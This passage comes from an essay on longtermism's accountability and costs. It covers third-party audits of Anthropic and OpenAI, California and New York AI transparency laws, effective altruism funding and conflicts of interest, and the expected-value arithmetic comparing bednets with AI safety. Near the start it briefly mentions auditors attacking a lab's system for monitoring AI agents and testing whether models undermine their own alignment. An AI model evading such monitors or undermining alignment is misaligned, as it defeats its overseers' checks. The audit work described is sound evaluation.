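METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). The November reports are also evidence that friendship would not keep METR quiet. METR says that in an earlier exercise, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

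Anthropic's freedom to end the arrangement whenever it likes seems the most important fact for accountability, though Gyges treats it as the least important. A bank can't remove its supervisor after a bad report, and the supervisor's employer can punish the bank. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing, but no other consequence has to follow. METR had acknowledged such limits before the arrangement began. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

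OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the groups that would work inside the company. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo has six people and four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors.

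Sam Altman had promised more in September, when he pledged employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the pilot did not keep that promise. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Researchers cited in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) say that if Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding.

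The quarrel became public less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, and Apollo's contract had provided for this. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls it essential that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A narrow assessment with that right is much better than one that readers mistake for a full inspection, but OpenAI still decides how much Apollo sees.

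### Transparency laws

Legislators in California and New York have put penalties behind some of these voluntary practices. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report safety concerns, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

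Under SB 53, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. People would survive such an incident and could investigate it. To enforce the law, a prosecutor only has to compare what a company did with what it said it would do, without proving anything about extinction.

This makes the law enforceable, but it also lets each company write much of the standard that others judge it by. A developer with a vague plan can comply more easily than one with a strict plan. Most incident reports also stay out of public view, so companies answer for them to a state office rather than to voters.

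Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it close to the Californian law, though companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Its duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027. Neither law lets an official stop a release. Both face federal opposition, as President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

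People worried about near-term problems and people worried about the distant future campaigned together for SB 53, a bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. Its sponsors included Encode, a youth-led group that has also campaigned against deepfakes; Economic Security California, which works on economic power; and the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead wrote the thesis on shaping the far future that critics of longtermism often quote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

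At least one prominent longtermist has worked to make companies accountable to a state government now, which counts against the charge that concern for the far future always puts off accountability.

Anthropic's political involvement is more awkward. Transformer reports that the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. One of them was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York assembly. Anthropic's employees have given $401,250 to campaigns supporting Bores, Wiener and two other politicians. Companies that oppose regulation also spend money on politics. But when a company helps elect the people who will write its rules, someone else needs to check those rules, even if they are good.

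### What FTX showed about donors

Donors usually face weaker scrutiny than companies do, since people who receive a donor's money have reason to be polite. Effective altruists learned this from FTX, whose Future Fund paid for longtermist projects. When the company collapsed in 2022, charities that had counted on promised grants suffered, and grantees had to return some of the money already paid out.

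*Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, a post by a member of the effective altruism movement, describes the boom from inside. To get a project funded, it was enough that "you had a pulse and sounded like an EA". About six months before the collapse, its author drafted but did not publish a warning about the movement's involvement in a congressional campaign, predicting that one bad news story could ruin the movement's reputation. Some others did speak up, but they went unheard in the excitement.

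People in the movement had some of the information they needed about Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its donors. But they had no institution that could make him answer questions, and the only consequence they could impose was to refuse his money. The punishment came from a court, which sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The long horizon was only partly to blame. FTX's customers lost their money in the present, and an ordinary audit could have found the shortfall. A movement that funded only bednets could have had the same patron and the same trouble. Long-term projects added another difficulty, because a grantmaker can lower the standards for them without early results exposing the change.

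Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, says in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That is hard to do in AI safety because a large share of the field's philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, which acknowledged this in 2025 and asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

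### The dispute over Anthropic's money

The most likely new funders are people who own Anthropic shares. The company's stock market debut in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion. At that price, the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion, according to Pollard. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

Anthropic has many personal ties to the effective altruism movement. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario has pledged through Giving What We Can to give away at least a tenth of his income. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered in early 2026 for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four rival developers combined.

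Anthropic's leaders play down their ties to effective altruism. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects examples. Daniela Amodei told Wired that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", which she considered "a bit of an outdated term".

Critics worry that Anthropic wealth will make people less willing to speak out. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another forum post, compares the situation to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work. Similarly, a safety group that depends on Anthropic wealth would find it harder to call for limits on Anthropic. For this reason, Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants people outside the movement to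 take the lead. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, goes further, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and the movement a dangerous cult.

Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company. Under Anthropic's policy, such reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. METR has strict rules on donations, but the Center for AI Safety and some other research groups have published no policy on gifts from employees of AI companies. The problem also affects the press. Transformer discloses in its article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

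Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says conflicts of interest are already causing harm. She accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a funder that thinks a pause is bad policy might also turn the group down. Because outsiders can't easily tell a biased refusal from a sincere one, conflicts of interest matter even when everyone involved means well.

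Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a different complaint, that the money circulates among friends. Nearly $490 million of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and much of it supports conferences, fellowships and think tanks for people already in the movement. These figures cover only one funder, and they don't show whether the money was wasted, since a new field has to train its own researchers and would look insular for a while even if it were doing well.

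Two defenders of effective altruism answer some of this criticism in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sees the scrutiny as a chance to open up and denies that effective altruism is the same thing as AI safety. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thinks it is good that the movement has no leader. Having no leader protects a movement from being taken over through its leader, but it also means that nobody is accountable when the movement as a whole goes wrong.

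Unlike FTX, Anthropic sells a real product, so a fall in its share price would make donors poorer without forcing charities to return past donations. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, but people who want the nonprofit to do good still have reason to hope that the shares rise.

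The argument about character is harder to settle. In the comments on *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, one reader complains that people in the movement give too little weight to conflicts of interest and insist on debating only a proposal's merits. Another doubts that money has corrupted many people, and suggests that those who went to work on making AI more powerful were never very worried about it. A third points out that corrupted people would also give thoughtful reasons. If so, nobody could tell from people's arguments alone whether they had been corrupted, which is a good reason to have rules about who may fund whom.

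Politics has intensified the dispute. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign by Trump administration officials to discredit worries about AI by attacking the effective altruism movement. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, accuses groups tied to the movement of pushing for tougher regulation. Williams makes nearly the opposite charge, that the movement is too close to the AI industry to restrain it. Meanwhile, public concern about AI has grown. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

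### Who can impose a consequence

Concern about the far future has led to some checks on AI companies today, though few can be enforced. Longtermists and their allies helped write a law that lets California fine a developer for breaking its own safety plan. People with similar worries staff the groups that now read Anthropic's private data and complain publicly about OpenAI's limits. Without that concern, the public would know less about both companies.

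Donors face few checks. A billionaire who gives to alignment research must obey the same tax and fraud laws as any other donor. Beyond that, the main check is the donor's reputation among people who often hope for the next grant. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that AI companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability mechanisms. A regulator with its own budget and a legal right to enter company premises would address that concern for AI companies, but there is no comparable proposal for donors.

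## Does concern for distant risks take attention and money from present harms?

A donor who accounted fully for every grant could still be drawing money away from people who need it more. Many critics of longtermism think something like this is happening with AI. They claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, such as biased hiring software, deepfakes and the loss of privacy, which researchers call the distraction hypothesis. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said in 2024 that putting all the focus on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

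The hypothesis could be true of some people and institutions but not others. Someone who reads about extinction might worry less about deepfakes. Newspapers and governments might drop deepfakes from their agendas even if the public still cared. Funders might move their money without the public or the government noticing. The best evidence is about individual opinion, but critics mostly worry about governments and funders.

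### Individual opinion

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

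Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines described AI as a threat to human existence, another's described its immediate harms, and the third's described its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

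Participants then rated various outcomes. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might combine two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether the problem would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three measures.

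The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The rise was 0.31 on a ten-point scale in Study 3, but the evidence for it was weak. The distraction hypothesis is about how the headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
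|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 effects were zero, you would expect three or four to pass that test by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

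If the headlines distracted people, the changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only the first is clearly different from zero. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance by 0.001. That narrow miss is not enough reason to ignore it, but the fall did not recur in Study 3. The unadjusted p-value there was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a real fall of 0.42 among the people in Study 3 is unlikely. However, half of the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one immediate harm chosen at random, whereas everyone in Study 3 was American and rated all of them. A small effect in Britain remains possible.

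Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They also rated the two as about equal in impact, which is odd if they took the existential outcomes literally. People may use such scales more to express general unease about AI than to compare outcomes.

Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about present harms, but their experiments provide little evidence about what ministers, editors or grantmakers do with limited time and money. A participant can give both deepfakes and extinction a 9 out of 10, but a legislature that spends a week on one bill has a week less for the others. Participants also read only five headlines, while an official may spend years hearing from lobbyists and advisers.

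Campaigners have found that talking about extinction is a poor way to get the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. The campaigners take extinction seriously, but they recommend talking about everyday harms to build support for regulation. A message that most people ignore can't distract them much from present harms. But Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely decide what happens. Existential risk could therefore dominate a government's agenda even if voters never took much interest in it.

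### Summits and legislatures

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) that concern for distant risks has drawn attention away from present harms. Their examples are the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries' talks on governing advanced AI. They say both gave priority to "speculative" catastrophes, mainly meaning ones nobody has observed, and left a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have documented.

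To fill the gap, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms and risks they found into 14 categories, ranging from discrimination against individuals to damage to the natural environment. The review is good evidence that governments had plenty of documented harms to discuss. It is much weaker evidence that governments neglected them, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues counted academic papers, not items on official agendas. Most of the papers also came from a database search that ended in July 2023, before the summit.

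The summit's programme partly supports this criticism. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British government said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar defence, comparing the summit to climate summits that concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss and air pollution for other occasions. This division of labour is reasonable if other meetings do address present harms.

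Swoboda and colleagues also set out the full argument that talk of existential risk is a distraction, in order to test it. In their version, such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. A further premise is that these effects would distract from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so they ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

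Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's release could have caused both the investment and the worry about distant risks. AI executives are also prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in theirs while playing risks down, so power and money seem to be enough to get an executive heard.

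The evidence on companies is more mixed. Google took an image generator offline in February 2024 because it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, so it did respond to a present problem that embarrassed it. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. They infer that OpenAI would rather suppress discussion of all harms than use distant ones as a distraction. This inference is weak because a company could silence its employees about present harms while its executives spoke publicly about distant ones.

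Swoboda and colleagues point to two politicians. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed laws against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Both examples are now out of date. California has a transparency law aimed at catastrophic risk, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Neither change looks much like distraction from present harms. Trump wanted AI companies to face fewer restrictions, and the order was lost both to people worried about bias and to people worried about catastrophe.

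Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the further premise, since rules made for one kind of risk may help with another. They concede that there can be trade-offs. A regulator worried about discrimination might require developers to remove biased material from their training data, a step that a regulator worried about an AI takeover might consider useless. They still conclude that the claims about distraction are "largely unsupported".

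Risto Uuk, one of the writers, works at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on existential risk and that published a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers can check the logic, but they have to rely on the writers to choose representative examples. A better test would compare how much time, how many staff and how many clauses of legislation governments gave to each kind of harm before and after 2023.

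Swoboda and colleagues have shown that critics haven't proved their case, but not that the critics' conclusion is false. Talk of existential risk might distract institutions in some way that isn't among the four effects, for example by drawing talented graduates away from research on discrimination. The hypothesis about political agendas remains open.

### What the budgets show

Money is easier to measure than attention, and Coefficient Giving funds bednets and vaccines as well as AI safety, so its budget is a good place to look for a trade-off. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

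Its spending on health has also jumped. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). GiveWell is a research group that looks for the health programmes that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives its totals from all donors. The AI safety totals below are sums of the estimates for the main funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

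| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, from Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| AI safety, from all the funders in Manifund's table | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |
| Global health, through GiveWell | $418 million | about $1 billion |

Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that it counts some grants twice. Its figure for Coefficient Giving is slightly higher than the funder's own because it includes grants for other catastrophic risks.

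Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so AI safety received about a third. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the organization is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, which would make AI safety's share about half. These shares are rough because its announced commitments for 2026 add up to more than $2 billion.

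AI safety can take a larger share of a funder's budget while health spending also grows. Suppose a funder gives $70 million to bednets and $30 million to AI safety one year, then $100 million and $150 million the next. The bednets' share falls from 70% to 40%, but the malaria charity has $30 million more to spend. Still, if the funder had never heard of AI safety, it might have spent all $250 million on bednets. Measuring distraction therefore requires knowing what funders would have done without their concern about AI, which budgets don't show. A cut to health in a year when the total budget grew would be stronger evidence of distraction.

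The total did grow in Coefficient Giving's case. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the assets of its main funder, Good Ventures, had risen by about half since the end of 2023. But Coefficient Giving's chief executive acknowledged in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

Belief in rapid AI progress seems to have increased Coefficient Giving's health budget in 2026. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion (2026)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that AI wealth and expectations about AI are "now setting budgets for bednets". Coefficient Giving's main stated reason for the increase is that it expects more donations later, from Good Ventures and others, and wants health charities to grow in time to use them. A secondary reason is that AI could make the world so much richer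 that poor countries would need less help, so health money would do more good now.

Some investments in AI companies even help pay for bednets. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI and biosecurity companies and, according to Manifund, by default donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation. It does this so that it won't profit when it funds work on AI policy. It expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

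This money may not last. Coefficient Giving calls the $1 billion a one-off surge, and its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that future donations depend on the price of some very volatile assets, how much of that wealth goes to philanthropy, and how much of the philanthropy goes to health. If AI companies lose much of their value, alignment researchers and malaria charities could lose funding at the same time.

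This evidence concerns health, but most critics who talk about distraction mean distraction from the harms AI already causes. Figures on funding for work on those harms are less complete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction were widely reported, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it. The extinction warnings evidently did not deter these donors, but the figures are three years old.

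Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is 120 times the size of the Ford Foundation's 2023 grant. Groups with that much more money can send more people to hearings and publish more reports, so critics have reason to worry about who gets heard. It is less clear that the smaller groups would otherwise have received any of the money, because the two fields seem to rely mostly on different donors. The fields also sometimes overlap, as in the OpenAI Foundation's AI safety programme, which also covers the effects of AI on young people.

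### Hupfer's objection

The philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, raises what she calls the Far-Future Priority Objection. She argues that if donors repeatedly choose the far future over people in need now, their combined choices move money away from the world's poorest people over time. This can happen even if no single donor intends it or makes a noticeable difference.

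Hupfer illustrates the pressure on donors with figures from Greaves and MacAskill. Spending $100 on bednets saves 0.025 lives on average. In expectation, the same $100 adds about 300,000 lives if spent on asteroid deflection, 200 million on pandemic preparedness and a trillion on preventing an AI takeover. On these figures, spending on preventing a takeover does 40 trillion times as much good as spending on bednets. Returns usually diminish as the best projects receive funding, but the returns on preventing a takeover would have to fall by that factor before bednets became the better choice.

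Hupfer's argument is also aimed at people who aren't strong longtermists, since they can accept all its premises. It needs only the usual longtermist premises about time and numbers, and the premise that donors should do as much good as they can with each dollar.

Longtermists often reply that their projects do no serious harm in the near term. Hupfer answers with the example of a law that doesn't mention a minority but gradually diverts resources the minority would have received to a better-off group nearby. After ten years, the minority is much poorer, and she thinks one could reasonably say the law has seriously harmed it.

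She then argues that longtermists have no good way to rule out such harm. If they forbid serious harm absolutely, they have to stop putting the future first. If they allow exceptions when enough is at stake, trillions of future lives will always be enough. Lundgren and Kudlek (2024) conclude in *What we owe (to) the present* that strong longtermism must be substantially weakened because it would permit harming people alive now. If Hupfer is right, a ban on harm that allows exceptions would not weaken strong longtermism enough.

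The most disputable step is the claim that withholding help is a form of harm. A state owes its citizens fair treatment, which is partly why the law in her example seems unjust, but a donor in California may have no similar obligation to a particular village in Malawi. In that case the donor does not harm the village by withholding help, although the village still goes without nets.

A more promising reply is to reject the premise about doing as much good as possible with each dollar. Someone who thinks the long-term future is a key moral priority can have other priorities too, and set aside money for them without asking which does the most good. Hupfer holds that longtermists are committed to efficiency. That is a fair description of those who came from effective altruism, but the definition of longtermism doesn't require that commitment.

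The pressure she describes exists. After Coefficient Giving increased its health budget, *Eric Dalva's quick takes* (2026) called the decision bad and argued that over ten years money would achieve far more in fields such as AI and biosecurity. Coefficient Giving had resisted that argument, at least for the year.

### Splitting the budget

Coefficient Giving resists letting distant risks take money from present harms, partly as a matter of policy. Its *Worldview Diversification* explains that the organization divides its money among four worldviews, each a set of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. One focuses on measurable improvements in people's health and wellbeing, one on preventing global catastrophes, one on scientific progress, and one on extending moral concern to animals.

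Coefficient Giving divides its money among several worldviews because it doubts that anyone can know which is best. If a funder did know, it should spend everything on that one. But there may be no common scale for comparing them. A person who cares most about the poor today and a person who adds up welfare over millions of years disagree about what kind of thing matters, and more data won't settle that. Dividing the money also has practical advantages. The best projects in each field run out, so funding several fields can do more good than putting everything into one. A funder that already works in several fields can also change course more easily.

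Coefficient Giving's policy protects health programmes from Hupfer's arithmetic because the funder doesn't weigh bednets and future lives in the same calculation. The reason for this separation comes from outside longtermism. Malaria charities keep their funding because the funder also holds a worldview in which people in need now have their own claim on its money. Coefficient Giving is therefore evidence that someone can worry about the far future without neglecting the poor, but it doesn't count against Hupfer's claim about what longtermism implies when people follow it alone.

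Some funders are much closer to the case she has in mind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area (2025)* puts the share for AI at 86%. Specialising isn't necessarily bad, since malaria funds don't pay for AI safety either. But if every donor specialised in AI, little money would go to the poor.

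A funder that divides its budget between present and future goals may miss options that would serve both better, as *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification (2023)* points out. Suppose a health team can fund a project worth 10 to people now and nothing to the future, or one worth 9 now and 8 later. A catastrophe team can fund a project worth 10 to the future and nothing now, or one worth 9 later and 8 now. If each team picks the best project by its own standard, together they achieve 10 for the present and 10 for the future. If both picked the other project, they would achieve 17 for each. The teams could agree to switch, but to find such deals they need to estimate how their projects affect each other's goals.

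The bigger problem for people who depend on the health budget is that the funder can change its mind. Coefficient Giving writes that it might choose differently if it came to believe that one worldview "overwhelmingly dominates". A longtermist who accepted the figures Hupfer cites would already believe this. Families in malarial regions have no say in that decision, and a multi-year funding commitment would protect them better than a philosophy the funder is free to revise. But the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving promised in July covers only 2026.

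## How much of the case rests on numbers nobody can check?

Bednets look poor in Hupfer's argument because every $100 spent on preventing an AI takeover is estimated to save a trillion future lives. That figure is the product of two estimates by Greaves and MacAskill: how many people will live if humanity survives, and how much the money improves humanity's chance of surviving. Nobody can check either estimate, so it matters how wrong they could be before bednets became the better choice.

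### How many people could live

Greaves and MacAskill first estimate how long humanity might last. Homo sapiens has survived natural dangers for over 200,000 years, which suggests it could expect to survive them for at least another 87,000 years. Mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average, and Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many people will be alive at one time, starting from a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

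The six scenarios come from the work behind Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*. Each scenario's estimate of future lives is the number of centuries civilisation lasts multiplied by the number of lives a century can hold. "Digital life" means conscious computer programs whose welfare would matter at least as much as a person's.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
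|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The hundred trillion lives in the top row require only ten billion births a century for as long as a typical mammal species lasts. The figure in the bottom row is 10³¹ times larger.

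With a range that wide, the largest scenario almost entirely determines the average. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure that humanity will stay on Earth and gives the remaining 0.01% to biological humans filling the Milky Way. The Earth scenario adds about 10¹⁴ lives to her expected total, and the Milky Way scenario adds 10³². Doubling her estimate for Earth would change the total by one part in 10¹⁸. Even a 50% chance of no future at all would only halve it.

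The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* assumes that the number of future lives lies between 10²³ and 10⁵⁴, with every power of ten equally likely. The average is 1.4 × 10⁵², although there is a 94% chance that the true number is smaller. This average depends almost entirely on the chosen upper limit, so raising that limit to 10⁵⁵ would make it nearly ten times larger.

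Newberry puts the expected number of future lives at about 10³⁰ but warns that this estimate is less robust because it depends on several simplifying assumptions. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, which they consider too low. They argue that ruling out space settlement would be overconfident, and ask whether learning that humanity had spread across many solar systems would surprise you as much as winning the lottery. Because readers may distrust a case that depends on such scenarios, they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ lives and with 10¹⁴. The 10¹⁴ figure gives no weight to space settlement or digital life.

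### Bednets against a hundred trillion lives

At $4,000 a life, $1 billion of bednets saves 250,000 people. If 10¹⁴ people will live in the future if humanity survives, then lowering the risk of extinction by x is worth x × 10¹⁴ future lives. This equals the 250,000 lives saved by bednets when x is 250,000 ÷ 10¹⁴, or 2.5 in a billion. If the risk of extinction were 5%, the $1 billion would have to lower it to 4.99999975% to match the bednets.

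So longtermists can make the comparison work without assuming that humanity will settle other galaxies, but they still have to assume that $1 billion can buy a reduction of that size and that humanity, once it has escaped the danger, will survive for about a million years. Half of the hundred trillion people would be born more than 500,000 years from now.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate what $100 achieves in three fields, measured in lives or the equivalent. Their results depend heavily on which estimate of the number of future lives they use.

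| $100 spent on | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, bednets do about 800 times as much good as looking for asteroids and slightly more than preparing for pandemics. Only AI safety does more good than bednets, by a factor of 4,000.

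The asteroid estimate has the best evidence because it starts from the 1-in-150-million chance of a large impact in the next hundred years. Greaves and MacAskill multiply this by two assumed figures: a 1% chance that such an impact would kill everyone, and a 5% cut in that risk from deflecting the asteroid or storing food. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion.

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen work would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these figures imply that the work would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. They present the 0.1% as a cautious reading of surveys in which experts gave higher numbers, but the 1% is their own guess.

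A longtermist who leaves out space settlement and digital life therefore has to rest the comparison on AI, where the estimate of what money achieves has the least evidence behind it. But even if the 1% were 4,000 times too high, AI safety would still match bednets, so the money would only have to prevent one in every 400,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. It's hard to be confident that $1 billion of research would achieve less than that, or that it would do any good at all, since research meant to make AI safer might help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

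The figure for bednets is also incomplete, because Greaves and MacAskill count only lives saved in the near future. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) concludes that it is not in standard population models. To see how that could happen, suppose the size of each generation is always proportional to the size of the last. Saving 250,000 people out of 8 billion would then make every later generation about 0.003% larger. That would add 3 billion people to a future of 10¹⁴, compared with the 1 billion that Greaves and MacAskill estimate for $1 billion of AI safety work.

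That result disappears if food, land or people's preferences hold the population at a fixed level, because extra children today would then make no difference to its size in ten thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios use such fixed levels. A fixed level seems more realistic over a million years, but nobody can test that assumption, and the ranking of bednets and AI safety can depend on it.

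### How long an effect has to last

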